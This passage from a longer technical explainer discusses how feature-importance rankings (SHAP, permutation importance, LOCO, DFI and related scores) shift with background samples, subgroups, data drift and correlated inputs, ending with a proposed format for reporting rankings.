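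Each ranking was split into quarters, and agreement was measured in two ways, both of which give 1 if the rankings are identical. The first measures whether each quarter contains the same inputs, and it rose from 0.868 with 100 rows to 0.924 with 1,000. The second measures whether neighbouring inputs appear in the same order, and it rose from 0.432 to 0.644. Agreement on the order was lowest in the second quarter of the ranking, where it rose from 0.269 to 0.476.

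The order measure is very strict. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, swapping two neighbours in a group of three lowers the group's order score from 1 to 0. The low scores could therefore come from many small swaps, and the first measure suggests that inputs seldom moved far.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied feature rankings for individual people in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They explained each prediction of a trained model five times, with a new random background of 100 rows each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs. The table gives their results for FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. Two of the data sets concern credit risk, and the third concerns the onset of diabetes.

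| Data set | Inputs | People explained | Pairs of runs with different top inputs | People whose top input changed at least once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German Credit | 16 | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

On Give Me Some Credit, the set of three highest-ranked inputs differed in 49% of pairs. Increasing the background to 1,600 rows reduced this to 19%. The scores changed little between runs, but a small change can reorder inputs with similar scores.

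One applicant in the German Credit data had a 94% predicted probability of being a bad credit risk. In one run, the top three inputs were the amount of credit, the number of existing credits and the length of the loan. In another, they were savings, checking account and credit history. Across the five runs, the number of existing credits ranked anywhere from 2nd to 11th. This much variation is unusual, as the typical applicant in that data set had three inputs that stayed in the top three in at least four runs.

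SHAP's KernelExplainer also adds randomness by sampling which sets of inputs to treat as known when there are too many to try them all, and a larger background can't remove this noise. Give Me Some Credit has ten inputs and only 1,024 sets, and Hwang and colleagues allowed enough evaluations to cover them, so the backgrounds probably caused most of the disagreement there. German Credit has 16 inputs and 65,536 sets. Even with all the training data as the background, about 9% to 13% of pairs of runs for the neural networks had different inputs in their top three.

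Hwang and colleagues also retrained the models with different random seeds. On the two smaller data sets, this generally changed the explanations more than a new background did. But retraining produces a different f, so those changes are not ranking reversals in the sense used here.

### A stable background can be a different background

Random samples from the same population all estimate the same scores, and the estimates vary less as the samples get larger. K-means, another common way to shorten the calculation, groups similar training rows and uses one representative row for each group. These representatives hardly change from run to run, so the rankings hardly change either.

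However, the K-means representatives have a different distribution from the training data. Hwang and colleagues compared the three most important inputs under each shortened background with those under the full training data. For a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the sets differed in 89% of comparisons when the background came from K-means and 6% when it was a random sample. An analyst who reran the K-means version several times would see nearly the same ranking each time and might wrongly conclude that it matched the ranking for the full training data.

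### Comparing people with similar people

Albini, Long and colleagues (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* that analysts should choose the background to fit the question. A rejected applicant usually wants to know what distinguishes them from similar applicants who got a loan. Albini and colleagues therefore build each applicant's background from the 100 most similar training rows for which the model made the opposite decision.

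In the crude loan model, the applicant with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $4,000 got −10 for each input when compared with the average applicant. Suppose the bank approves scores of at least 80, so this applicant's score of 70 is too low. Suppose also that the most similar approved applicants have an average income of $52,000 and an average balance of $6,000. Compared with them, the applicant gets only −2 for income but still gets −10 for balance. From this second comparison, the applicant can see that a modest increase in savings could be enough for approval.

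Albini and colleagues tested their method with boosted trees on home-equity credit, LendingClub loans and wine quality. For up to 4,000 cases with an unfavourable prediction in each data set, they simulated a person who changes only the highest-ranked inputs until the prediction is reversed. They measured the size of the change by how far the person's percentile moved on each input. On all three data sets, using similar cases as the background led to a smaller change more often than a larger one, compared with backgrounds drawn from all the training data, rows with a different label, or rows with a different prediction.

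However, the test doesn't isolate the effect of the background. With the new method, each simulated person's comparison group determined the direction in which they changed each input. With the other backgrounds, everyone used the same directions, based on correlations in the training data. Some of the new method's advantage may therefore come from better directions rather than better rankings. The simulation also assumes that people can change one input without affecting the others.

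*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of SHAP that can generate a similar background of counterfactual cases. These are altered versions of the input that lead to a different decision.

### Rankings within subgroups

A ranking for a whole population can also hide different rankings within it. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, study a model that switches between two formulas. With coefficients chosen for illustration, it is

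f = 3·x1 + x2 if x6 is negative, and 2·x3 + 2·x4 if x6 is positive.

All the inputs are independent and standard normal, and the target is f plus independent noise. The table gives permutation importance under squared error. The last two rows come from shuffling values only within the subgroup.

| Rows used | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 9 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
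| x6 negative | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x6 positive | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

x1 ties for first place overall, but it has no effect on half the population. x6 is just as important overall and has no importance within either half, because it matters only by deciding which formula applies.

Explaining one prediction at a time doesn't necessarily solve this. For a case with x1 = 0.2, x2 = 0, x3 = 2 and a negative x6, the model uses only x1 and x2, but SHAP with the whole population as background gives 0.45 to x1 and 1.0 to x3. x3 gets credit because, when SHAP adds it before x6, the x6 values still come from the background rows. Half of those rows have a positive x6, and x3 matters in them.

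Amoukou and Brunel regard this as a flaw in SHAP, because x3 has no effect on f near this case. The score is reasonable for a comparison with the whole population, but it doesn't show which features matter when x6 is negative. To show that, the background should contain only rows with a negative x6, which gives x3 a score of zero. *GRANITE* (2026) uses this approach, dividing the input space into regions and restricting the background distribution to one region at a time.

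In real data, nobody knows in advance where the regions are. Amoukou and Brunel find them with a regional version of LOCO. They record the rise in error separately for each row, so each row has one importance per input. They then cluster rows with similar importances and report the averages in each cluster. *VINE* (2019) had earlier proposed the term "regional explanations" for methods like this, which describe a group of cases that depart from the model's overall behaviour.

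Wagner's *Partial and Individual Permutation Feature Importance* uses a method that Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl introduced in 2018. We compute an input's partial importance at a particular value by giving every row that value and measuring the average rise in error. Repeating this across the input's range gives a curve whose average height is the ordinary permutation importance. We can also draw one curve per row to see which cases contribute most.

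Wagner applied this to a random forest for the Boston housing data. The percentage of residents whom the data set classifies as having "lower status" had a much larger partial importance at values below 10%. Wagner then fitted a one-split decision tree to predict the importance of this percentage for each row from the other inputs. The tree split on distance to employment centres, and the importance of the percentage also differed between the two sides of that split.

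When Wagner simulated a linear model without interactions, partial importance was high at extreme values, since replacing an ordinary value with an extreme one changes the prediction a lot. The high importance below 10% in Boston therefore doesn't show an interaction by itself. The split on distance is better evidence of one, but Wagner examined the importance of only one input, so the analysis doesn't show whether any inputs changed rank.

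### Changes over time

The inputs to a deployed model also change over time. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, tested how much this affects explanations of a fraud detector. Ozechi trained the detector on the earliest 60% of a set of card transactions and split the rest into four consecutive windows of 59,054 transactions each.

The detector was an Isolation Forest, which splits the data at random and flags transactions that it separates from the others after few splits. Ozechi trained it once and explained its outputs with ExIFFI, a score designed for such forests. At each split on a transaction's path, ExIFFI credits the input used for the split, and gives more credit if the split leaves few training rows on the transaction's side.

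In each window, between 54% and 70% of the 376 inputs had a significantly different distribution than in training. Statistical tests found no change in the relationship between the inputs and fraud. The rankings of the inputs in adjacent windows had correlations of 0.81 to 0.83, so the input distribution can change without causing large reversals in the rankings.

Many smaller reversals are still possible with these correlations. If the importance scores in two windows followed a joint normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.82 would mean that about 19% of all pairs of inputs had switched order. The correlations are also only between neighbouring windows, and changes could accumulate over longer periods.

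Using ExIFFI may have helped keep the rankings stable. Its weights come from the number of training rows at each split, which doesn't change after training, so a new period affects the ranking only through the transactions being explained. A team that used SHAP and replaced the background with recent data every month would change both the transactions and the comparison group.

Ozechi also checked whether the highest-ranked inputs still affected the detector's output. Replacing a transaction's top five inputs with their training medians changed the anomaly score by 3.49% on average in the first window and 3.17% in the last, a relative fall of 9.1%. Replacing random inputs changed it far less, so the explanations still identified relevant inputs. Ozechi notes that the study covers only one data set, one type of detector and one explanation method.

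### Explaining a change in the average prediction

A lender whose approval rate has changed may want to know which changes among applicants caused it. Shapley values can also divide up the change in approval rate. We move parts of the input distribution from their old state to their new one, instead of revealing inputs one at a time.

For the AND rule, suppose the share of applicants with permanent jobs rises from 10% to 90%, the share with clean records falls from 90% to 10%, and the two remain independent throughout. If jobs change first, the approval rate goes from 9% to 81% and then back to 9%. If records change first, it goes from 9% to 1% and then back to 9%. Averaged over the two orders, the change in jobs adds 40 percentage points to the approval rate and the change in records subtracts 40.

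The approval rate is the same before and after, although the importance ranking for an approved applicant has reversed. Conversely, raising everyone's income by the same amount changes a linear model's average output but not the variance shares of its inputs. Monitoring the average prediction therefore doesn't show whether the importance ranking has changed.

When inputs are dependent, it is less clear which parts of the distribution to change. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) uses the splits of a decision tree to define them. A tree's average prediction depends only on the proportion of rows that go each way at each split, so the paper treats each proportion as one part and applies the Shapley formula to the parts.

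Bewley and colleagues tried this on a tree with 12 leaves that predicts California house prices. Moving from low-income to high-income areas raised the average prediction by $60,400. More houses had over six rooms, and fewer of those houses had more than one bedroom. These two changes accounted for more than half of the increase. They suggest that the second change may reflect more rooms for leisure.

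For a forest, the proportions in one tree don't fully determine the average prediction, so the method adds an unexplained remainder. It analyses each tree separately and keeps the one with the smallest remainder. In a forest of 100 trees that predicts whether breast tumours are malignant, the remainder ranged from 0.4% to 31.2% of the change. For neural networks, the method first fits a decision tree designed to keep the remainder small.

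Bewley and colleagues tested the method on 250 changes of population between US states and years in Census data. The average remainder was below 6% for every type of model. Even a remainder this small doesn't make an explanation unique, because another tree in the same forest could have nearly as small a remainder but split on other inputs, and so explain the same change differently.

### Mistaking a different population for a different relationship

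So far the model has been the same in both populations. When researchers compare outcomes in two populations, they often don't know whether the relationship between inputs and outcome is the same in both. If one hospital has a lower death rate than another, its patients may be healthier or its care may be better.

Economists often separate these explanations with the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. It fits a linear regression in each population, H and K, and divides the difference in average outcomes (K minus H) into two sums:

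- the part due to different inputs: Σ (mean of xj in K − mean of xj in H) × coefficient in H
- the part due to a different relationship: Σ (coefficient in K − coefficient in H) × mean of xj in K.

*Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) extends the linear decomposition of outcome differences to nonlinear models by replacing the linear terms with those of a functional ANOVA or with accumulated local effects. The paper shows that the extended method can report a difference between two populations in how the inputs relate to the outcome, even when that relationship is identical in both.

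Suppose f = x1 + x2 in both populations, H and K, with independent inputs. Both inputs have mean zero, except in K, where x1 has mean 3. Each ANOVA effect must average zero in its own population, so the effect of x1 is x1 in H and x1 − 3 in K. To compare the relationships, the method averages both effects over the people in H, which gives 0 and −3. It therefore attributes a difference of −3 to a change in how x1 affects the outcome, although f hasn't changed.

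The constant term changes by +3, so the total attributed to a different relationship is correctly zero. But the breakdown by input, which is the reason for using the method, is wrong.

Accumulated local effects avoid the problem in this example only if they are centred the same way in both populations. Interactions create a further difficulty. For f = x1·x2, the slope of x1's effect is the mean of x2, so if x2 averages 0 in H and 3 in K, the effect of x1 is flat in H and has a slope of 3 in K. If x1 averages 1 in H, the method attributes a difference of 3 to a changed relationship between x1 and the outcome.

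Quintero and colleagues prove that, for an additive function of independent inputs, functional ANOVA avoids the error only if every term has the same average in both populations. They also show that, for discrete inputs and under some smoothness conditions, a decomposition can avoid the error in all cases only if it does not depend on the input distribution. They conjecture that a similar result holds for continuous inputs.

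A decomposition that always uses a uniform distribution meets this condition, but it counts combinations of inputs that may never occur. Quintero and colleagues leave this conflict unresolved. Using the same distribution for both decompositions, such as one that pools the two populations, partly solves the problem. Identical functions then have identical terms, so the false difference disappears. But if the two functions are separately fitted models, each must still make predictions for people from the other population, who may be unlike anyone in its training data.

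## Choosing an importance measure and reporting its distribution

Because a ranking depends on both the score and the population, an analyst choosing a score first needs to know what the ranking is for. Most uses come down to one of four questions about an input:

- Does the model use it?
- How much accuracy would we lose by not collecting it?
- How much does it reveal about the output to someone who knows nothing else?
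- What would happen if someone changed it in the world?

### What a score of zero means

Raskutti and colleagues compare importance measures by the condition an input must meet to count as irrelevant. They call each condition a "null importance". One example is the global null described earlier, under which changing an input alone never changes f. For each question, the table gives a score and what a score of zero means.

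| Question | Score | Meaning of zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the model use the input? | Average squared change in f when the input is shuffled | The output stayed the same on every shuffled row |
| How much accuracy would we lose without it? | LOCO | A model refitted without the input predicts equally well |
| How much does it reveal alone? | First-order index | The average output is the same at every value of the input |
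| What if someone changed it in the world? | None that uses only the model and the data | Setting the input to a different value leaves the outcome's distribution unchanged |

The score in the first row is permutation importance computed without the target y. Ordinary permutation importance can be zero for an input that an inaccurate model uses, because shuffling may improve some predictions as much as it worsens others. Squaring the changes in output also prevents increases and decreases from cancelling. These can cancel in a partial dependence plot, which shows the average output at each value of an input. For f = x1·x2 with independent inputs that average zero, the plot for x1 is flat.

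Whether an input's LOCO score is zero depends on how the analyst measures accuracy. In one of Raskutti and colleagues' simulated data sets, some inputs affect only how much the outcome varies, not its average. Dropping them does not increase squared error, but an insurer would need them to estimate how uncertain each prediction is.

Similarly, a first-order index of zero doesn't mean the input and output are independent. In the product model, x1 doesn't change the average output, but the output varies more when x1 is far from zero. Mutual information, which is zero only when two variables are independent, would be positive here.

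An input can be irrelevant in one sense and relevant in another. Age is globally null in the crude loan model, but if older applicants tend to have larger balances, the bank would still fail demographic parity. This fairness criterion requires predictions to be independent of a protected attribute such as age. Raskutti and colleagues point out that demographic parity is also a null importance, but a statistical one that depends on the population as well as the formula.

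These definitions separate relevant inputs from irrelevant ones, but they don't rank the relevant ones. Two scores can mark the same inputs as irrelevant and still rank the others in opposite orders.

### Three rankings for one user

Suppose a clinic predicts recovery time with f = x1 + x2 + 0.5·x3. The inputs x1 and x2 are blood tests that measure nearly the same thing and have a correlation of 0.9, and x3 is an independent blood pressure reading. All three have variance 1, as in the earlier table of scores for this model. Every input is relevant in all of the first three senses.

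The clinic's manager first wants to know which inputs the formula responds to most. The two blood tests tie for first place. Shuffling either one produces an average squared change of 2 in the output, compared with 0.5 for shuffling blood pressure.

The manager also wants to save money by dropping one measurement. With an ideal refit, dropping blood pressure would raise the squared error by 0.25, and dropping one blood test would raise it by only 0.19. Blood pressure now ranks first, so the clinic should drop a blood test.

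Finally, the clinic has time for only one measurement at a patient's first visit. Either blood test explains 3.61 of the output's variance of 4.05, and blood pressure explains 0.25, so the blood tests rank first again.

The three rankings lead to a consistent plan. The clinic should do one blood test at the first visit and measure blood pressure later. Together, these two measurements explain 95% of the variance, slightly more than the two blood tests do.

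Importance methods also disagree on real data. Raskutti and colleagues applied twelve of them to 461 breast tumours, using 300 molecular measurements to distinguish two types of cancer. Integrated gradients, which adds up a model's gradients between a baseline and the actual input, gave a high score to the protein beta-catenin because the predicted probability changes steeply with it. The knockoff method found no evidence that beta-catenin adds information to the other measurements. The reverse was true for one microRNA. A biologist deciding which molecule to study next could therefore choose differently depending on the method, with no known correct ranking to check the choice against.

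### Changing an input in the world

The clinic might also want to know which reading a treatment should target. As with causal Shapley values, the answer depends on why the blood tests are correlated. Raising x1 by one unit raises the prediction by 1.9 on average if x1 causes x2, and by 1 if it doesn't. The data could be identical either way, so the clinic can't determine which is right from any score computed only from the data and f.

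Changing an input may also change the predicted recovery time without changing the actual recovery time. Raskutti and colleagues simulated inputs that are noisy measurements of hidden factors, where only the hidden factors affect the outcome. These inputs are relevant in every sense except the causal one. Similarly, a thermometer reading may help predict recovery, but cooling the thermometer won't affect the patient's recovery.

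A cause can also have no predictive value once other inputs are known. If a drug works only by lowering blood pressure, and the model already has the patient's blood pressure after treatment, the drug has a LOCO score of zero even though the patient would be worse off without it.

A randomised experiment would show whether an input has a causal effect on the outcome. Raskutti and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, an input whose values are assigned at random has no causal effect exactly when it is independent of the outcome. Without an experiment, the analyst has to make causal assumptions.

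### Attempts at a better single score

Several recent papers look for one score that handles correlated inputs properly, but they define "properly" differently. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) proposes that every importance measure should, at minimum, give an input zero exactly when it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other inputs give. Shapley values violate this requirement because they credit an unused input that is correlated with a useful one.

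This requirement makes sense for someone deciding what to collect, but it is too strict to apply to every score because it would rule out the first-order index, which the clinic needed for its first visit. Reyero Lobo and colleagues acknowledge that the purpose matters. They write that the number of rooms and the floor area overlap in predicting house prices, so an analyst interested in unique contributions should discount both, but one interested in predictive usefulness should not.

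In *Disentangled Feature Importance*, Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) instead want an input to get a positive score if it carries predictive information, even when the other inputs already contain all of it. No score can meet both requirements, because the earlier one gives zero to an input that only duplicates information in the others.

Their method, DFI, has three steps:

1. Convert the inputs x1, x2, ... into new variables z1, z2, ... that are independent of one another, while moving the data as little as possible.
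2. Compute the total index of each new variable.
3. Pass these scores back to the original inputs. Each input gets a share of every z score, equal to the score times the square of the rate at which the input changes with that z.

For two standard normal inputs with correlation 0.8, the first step gives

x1 = 0.894·z1 + 0.447·z2

x2 = 0.447·z1 + 0.894·z2.

If f = 5·x1, the scores of z1 and z2 are 25 × 0.8 = 20 and 25 × 0.2 = 5. Passing them back gives

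score of x1 = 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17

score of x2 = 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8.

Du and colleagues tested DFI on this function, with added noise and eight more irrelevant inputs. They averaged the results of 100 simulations with 2,000 rows each. The exact values, which follow from their formula for normal inputs, are:

| | x1, correlation 0.2 | x2, correlation 0.2 | x1, correlation 0.8 | x2, correlation 0.8 |
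| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LOCO | 24 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| DFI | 24.5 | 0.5 | 17 | 8 |

The estimates showed the same pattern. At a correlation of 0.2, every method in the comparison identified x1 as the important input. At 0.8, the LOCO score of x1 fell sharply, while its DFI score stayed above 16 and x2 received some credit.

Du and colleagues count this in DFI's favour, but LOCO ranks x1 first at both correlations and correctly gives zero to an input the formula doesn't use. DFI is better here only if you want to credit x2 for its correlation with x1.

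Shapley effects already do that. In a linear model with two standard normal inputs, the DFI formula simplifies to the formula for the Shapley effect, so both methods give 1.9, 1.9 and 0.25 for the clinic's model. With three correlated inputs, the two scores can differ. In the earlier example where an unused input is correlated with both terms of x2 + x3, its Shapley effect is 0.19 and its DFI score is 0.24. DFI's main practical advantage is speed, since it doesn't need a value for every set of inputs.

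### What the mapping assumes

There are many ways to convert correlated inputs into independent ones, and DFI's ranking depends on which the analyst chooses. Du and colleagues' framework also covers mappings that go through the inputs one at a time. Suppose we start with x2 in the example above. Then z1 is x2 itself, z2 is the part of x1 that x2 can't predict, and

x1 = 0.8·z1 + 0.6·z2.

Now f = 4·z1 + 3·z2, so the new variables score 16 and 9. Passing these scores back to the inputs gives 16 to x2 and 0.64 × 16 + 0.36 × 9 ≈ 13.5 to x1. The model doesn't use x2, yet x2 now ranks first, even though the model, the population and the correlation have not changed.

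Du and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They describe DFI as a family of scores, and recommend reporting the mapping and checking whether the ranking changes under other mappings. Their default mapping scales each input to the same variance, then minimises the squared distance between the old and new variables, with a small amount of smoothing.

The default mapping can also mislead when inputs have a curved relationship. In another simulation, y = 5·x1 plus noise, and x2 = 3·x1² plus noise. The exact Shapley effect of x2 is zero because x1 is equally likely to be positive or negative at any value of x2, so knowing x2 doesn't change the expected value of y. DFI still assigned some importance to x2, as did the paper's estimated Shapley values. Du and colleagues think this could be useful because x2 indicates the size of x1.

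MinShap, another recent score, replaces the Shapley average with the smallest contribution that an input makes to any set of other inputs. An input that becomes redundant once the others are known therefore scores zero. Both coins in the XOR example also score zero, because neither adds anything alone. In the tumour data, where most measurements were strongly correlated with at least one other, Raskutti and colleagues found that MinShap gave zero to all 300.

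### Scoring correlated inputs as a group

If the data can't separate the effects of two inputs, an analyst can score them together. For LOCO, this means removing both and refitting the model once. In the clinic's model, the two blood tests score 3.8 as a group, although each scores 0.19 alone.

A group score doesn't show which member the model uses, or whether one member alone would be enough. The score also depends on how the analyst chooses the groups. With ideal refits, adding an input to a group cannot lower the group's LOCO score, so larger groups tend to score higher.

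A group can score low even when its members have strong effects, because those effects can cancel. At a correlation of −0.9, the effects of the two blood tests mostly cancel, and the pair would score only 0.2, below blood pressure.

Du and colleagues grouped features to study HIV's resistance to an antibody. They had 611 samples and sorted the 832 features into 14 groups by biological function. Groups related to the antibody's binding site and to nearby sugar molecules scored highest, in line with an earlier analysis that used a different importance measure. However, the highest-scoring groups were correlated with each other, so the information they shared still had to be divided between them. DFI divides it by adding up the scores of each group's members, which requires the same assumptions about the mapping.

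### What a confidence interval covers

Gnasso computes a confidence interval for conditional Shapley importance by averaging the rows' contributions to the score and estimating the standard error from their variation. The method uses one part of the data to model the dependence among the inputs and another to score the rows.

In simulations with 500 rows and independent inputs, the 95% intervals contained the true score 91% to 96% of the time. When two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, this fell to 73% for one and 68% for the other. More data didn't help, because the estimated standard errors were too small. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends scoring the inputs as a group or estimating the standard error by resampling the data.

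An input's rank can also be uncertain when its interval excludes zero. In California housing data, latitude and longitude had scores of 1.70 and 1.66 billion squared dollars, with standard errors of 0.10 and 0.07 billion. Both scores are clearly above zero, but they are too close together to rank. To compare two inputs, an analyst should compute the difference in their contributions for each row and put an interval around the average difference.

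Even a perfect interval covers only sampling uncertainty, for one score and one population. Gnasso illustrates how the choice of score matters with f = 2·x1 + x3, where the unused x2 has a correlation of 0.8 with x1. The conditional importance of x2 is 1.28 and its marginal importance is 0. In 60 simulated data sets, the conditional interval excluded zero every time, while the marginal interval excluded it in only 5%. Both results are correct because the intervals are for different quantities.

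The same is true of the population. In Gnasso's example, x1 has a conditional importance of 2.72 and x3 has 1. If x3's standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, its importance would be 4 and it would rank first. Collecting more data from the original population would only narrow the interval around 1.

### A format for reporting a ranking

An interval can't cover these choices, so the analyst has to report them. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that explain individual predictions. It is based on five choices that determine a method's scores: the value function, the reference that a prediction is compared with, the path from that reference to the actual input, the distribution of any perturbed inputs, and the rule by which some methods pass credit back through a neural network. They argue that dependence on the baseline is a fault only when researchers leave the baseline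 unstated or present the result as the only correct one.

A list of technical choices is useful to other researchers, but a doctor or loan applicant may not know what to conclude from it. Günther and colleagues therefore propose explanation cards, on which a model's provider also states which conclusions a reader can and cannot draw.

One of their cards is for a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. The patient is 43 and has a SHAP score of −0.22 for age. SHAP scores for age rise among older patients, so the doctor might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. That can be wrong if age interacts with other inputs, because changing the age would also change the SHAP scores of those inputs.

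To check, the provider takes the 50 most similar patients, varies the age of each while holding the other inputs fixed, and plots the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. If these are close, the doctor can use the plot to see roughly how the prediction changes with age. If they are far apart, the card includes a warning against using the plot this way.

Günther and colleagues argue that such cards could help providers comply with Article 13 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their professional users to interpret the output. The requirement applies to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2027 and to those built into regulated products from August 2028.

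A short table ranking inputs across a population can combine the two proposals. This example uses the crude loan model with invented data.

| Entry | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Question | Which inputs does the lending formula respond to most? |
| Model | Income + 5 × balance, in thousands of dollars; fixed, with no refitting |
| Population | 10,000 applicants from this year; standard deviations of $20,000 for income and $3,000 for balance |
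| Background sample | The same 10,000 applicants |
| Kind of removal | Marginal: each input shuffled among all applicants |
| Dependence | Correlation of 0.5 between income and balance; shuffling ignores it |
| Interactions | None |
| Ranking | Income 800, balance 450, age 0 (average squared change in the score) |
| Second distribution | With a standard deviation of $10,000 for income: balance 450, income 200, age 0 |
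| Conclusions to avoid | That age is unrelated to the score, or that raising an applicant's income would leave their balance unchanged |

If incomes and balances are roughly normal, the 95% intervals for the first ranking are about 800 ± 27 and 450 ± 15. These intervals are far apart, but the ranking reverses under the second distribution.

The second distribution should be one that the model could plausibly be used on, such as last year's applicants, a particular region or the customers of a new branch. An analyst who has no data for it can reweight the existing rows, as Hart and Gremaud do. Reporting where the ranking changes also helps. Here income and balance tie when the standard deviation of income is $15,000, so a branch manager who knows how much local incomes vary can tell which ranking applies.
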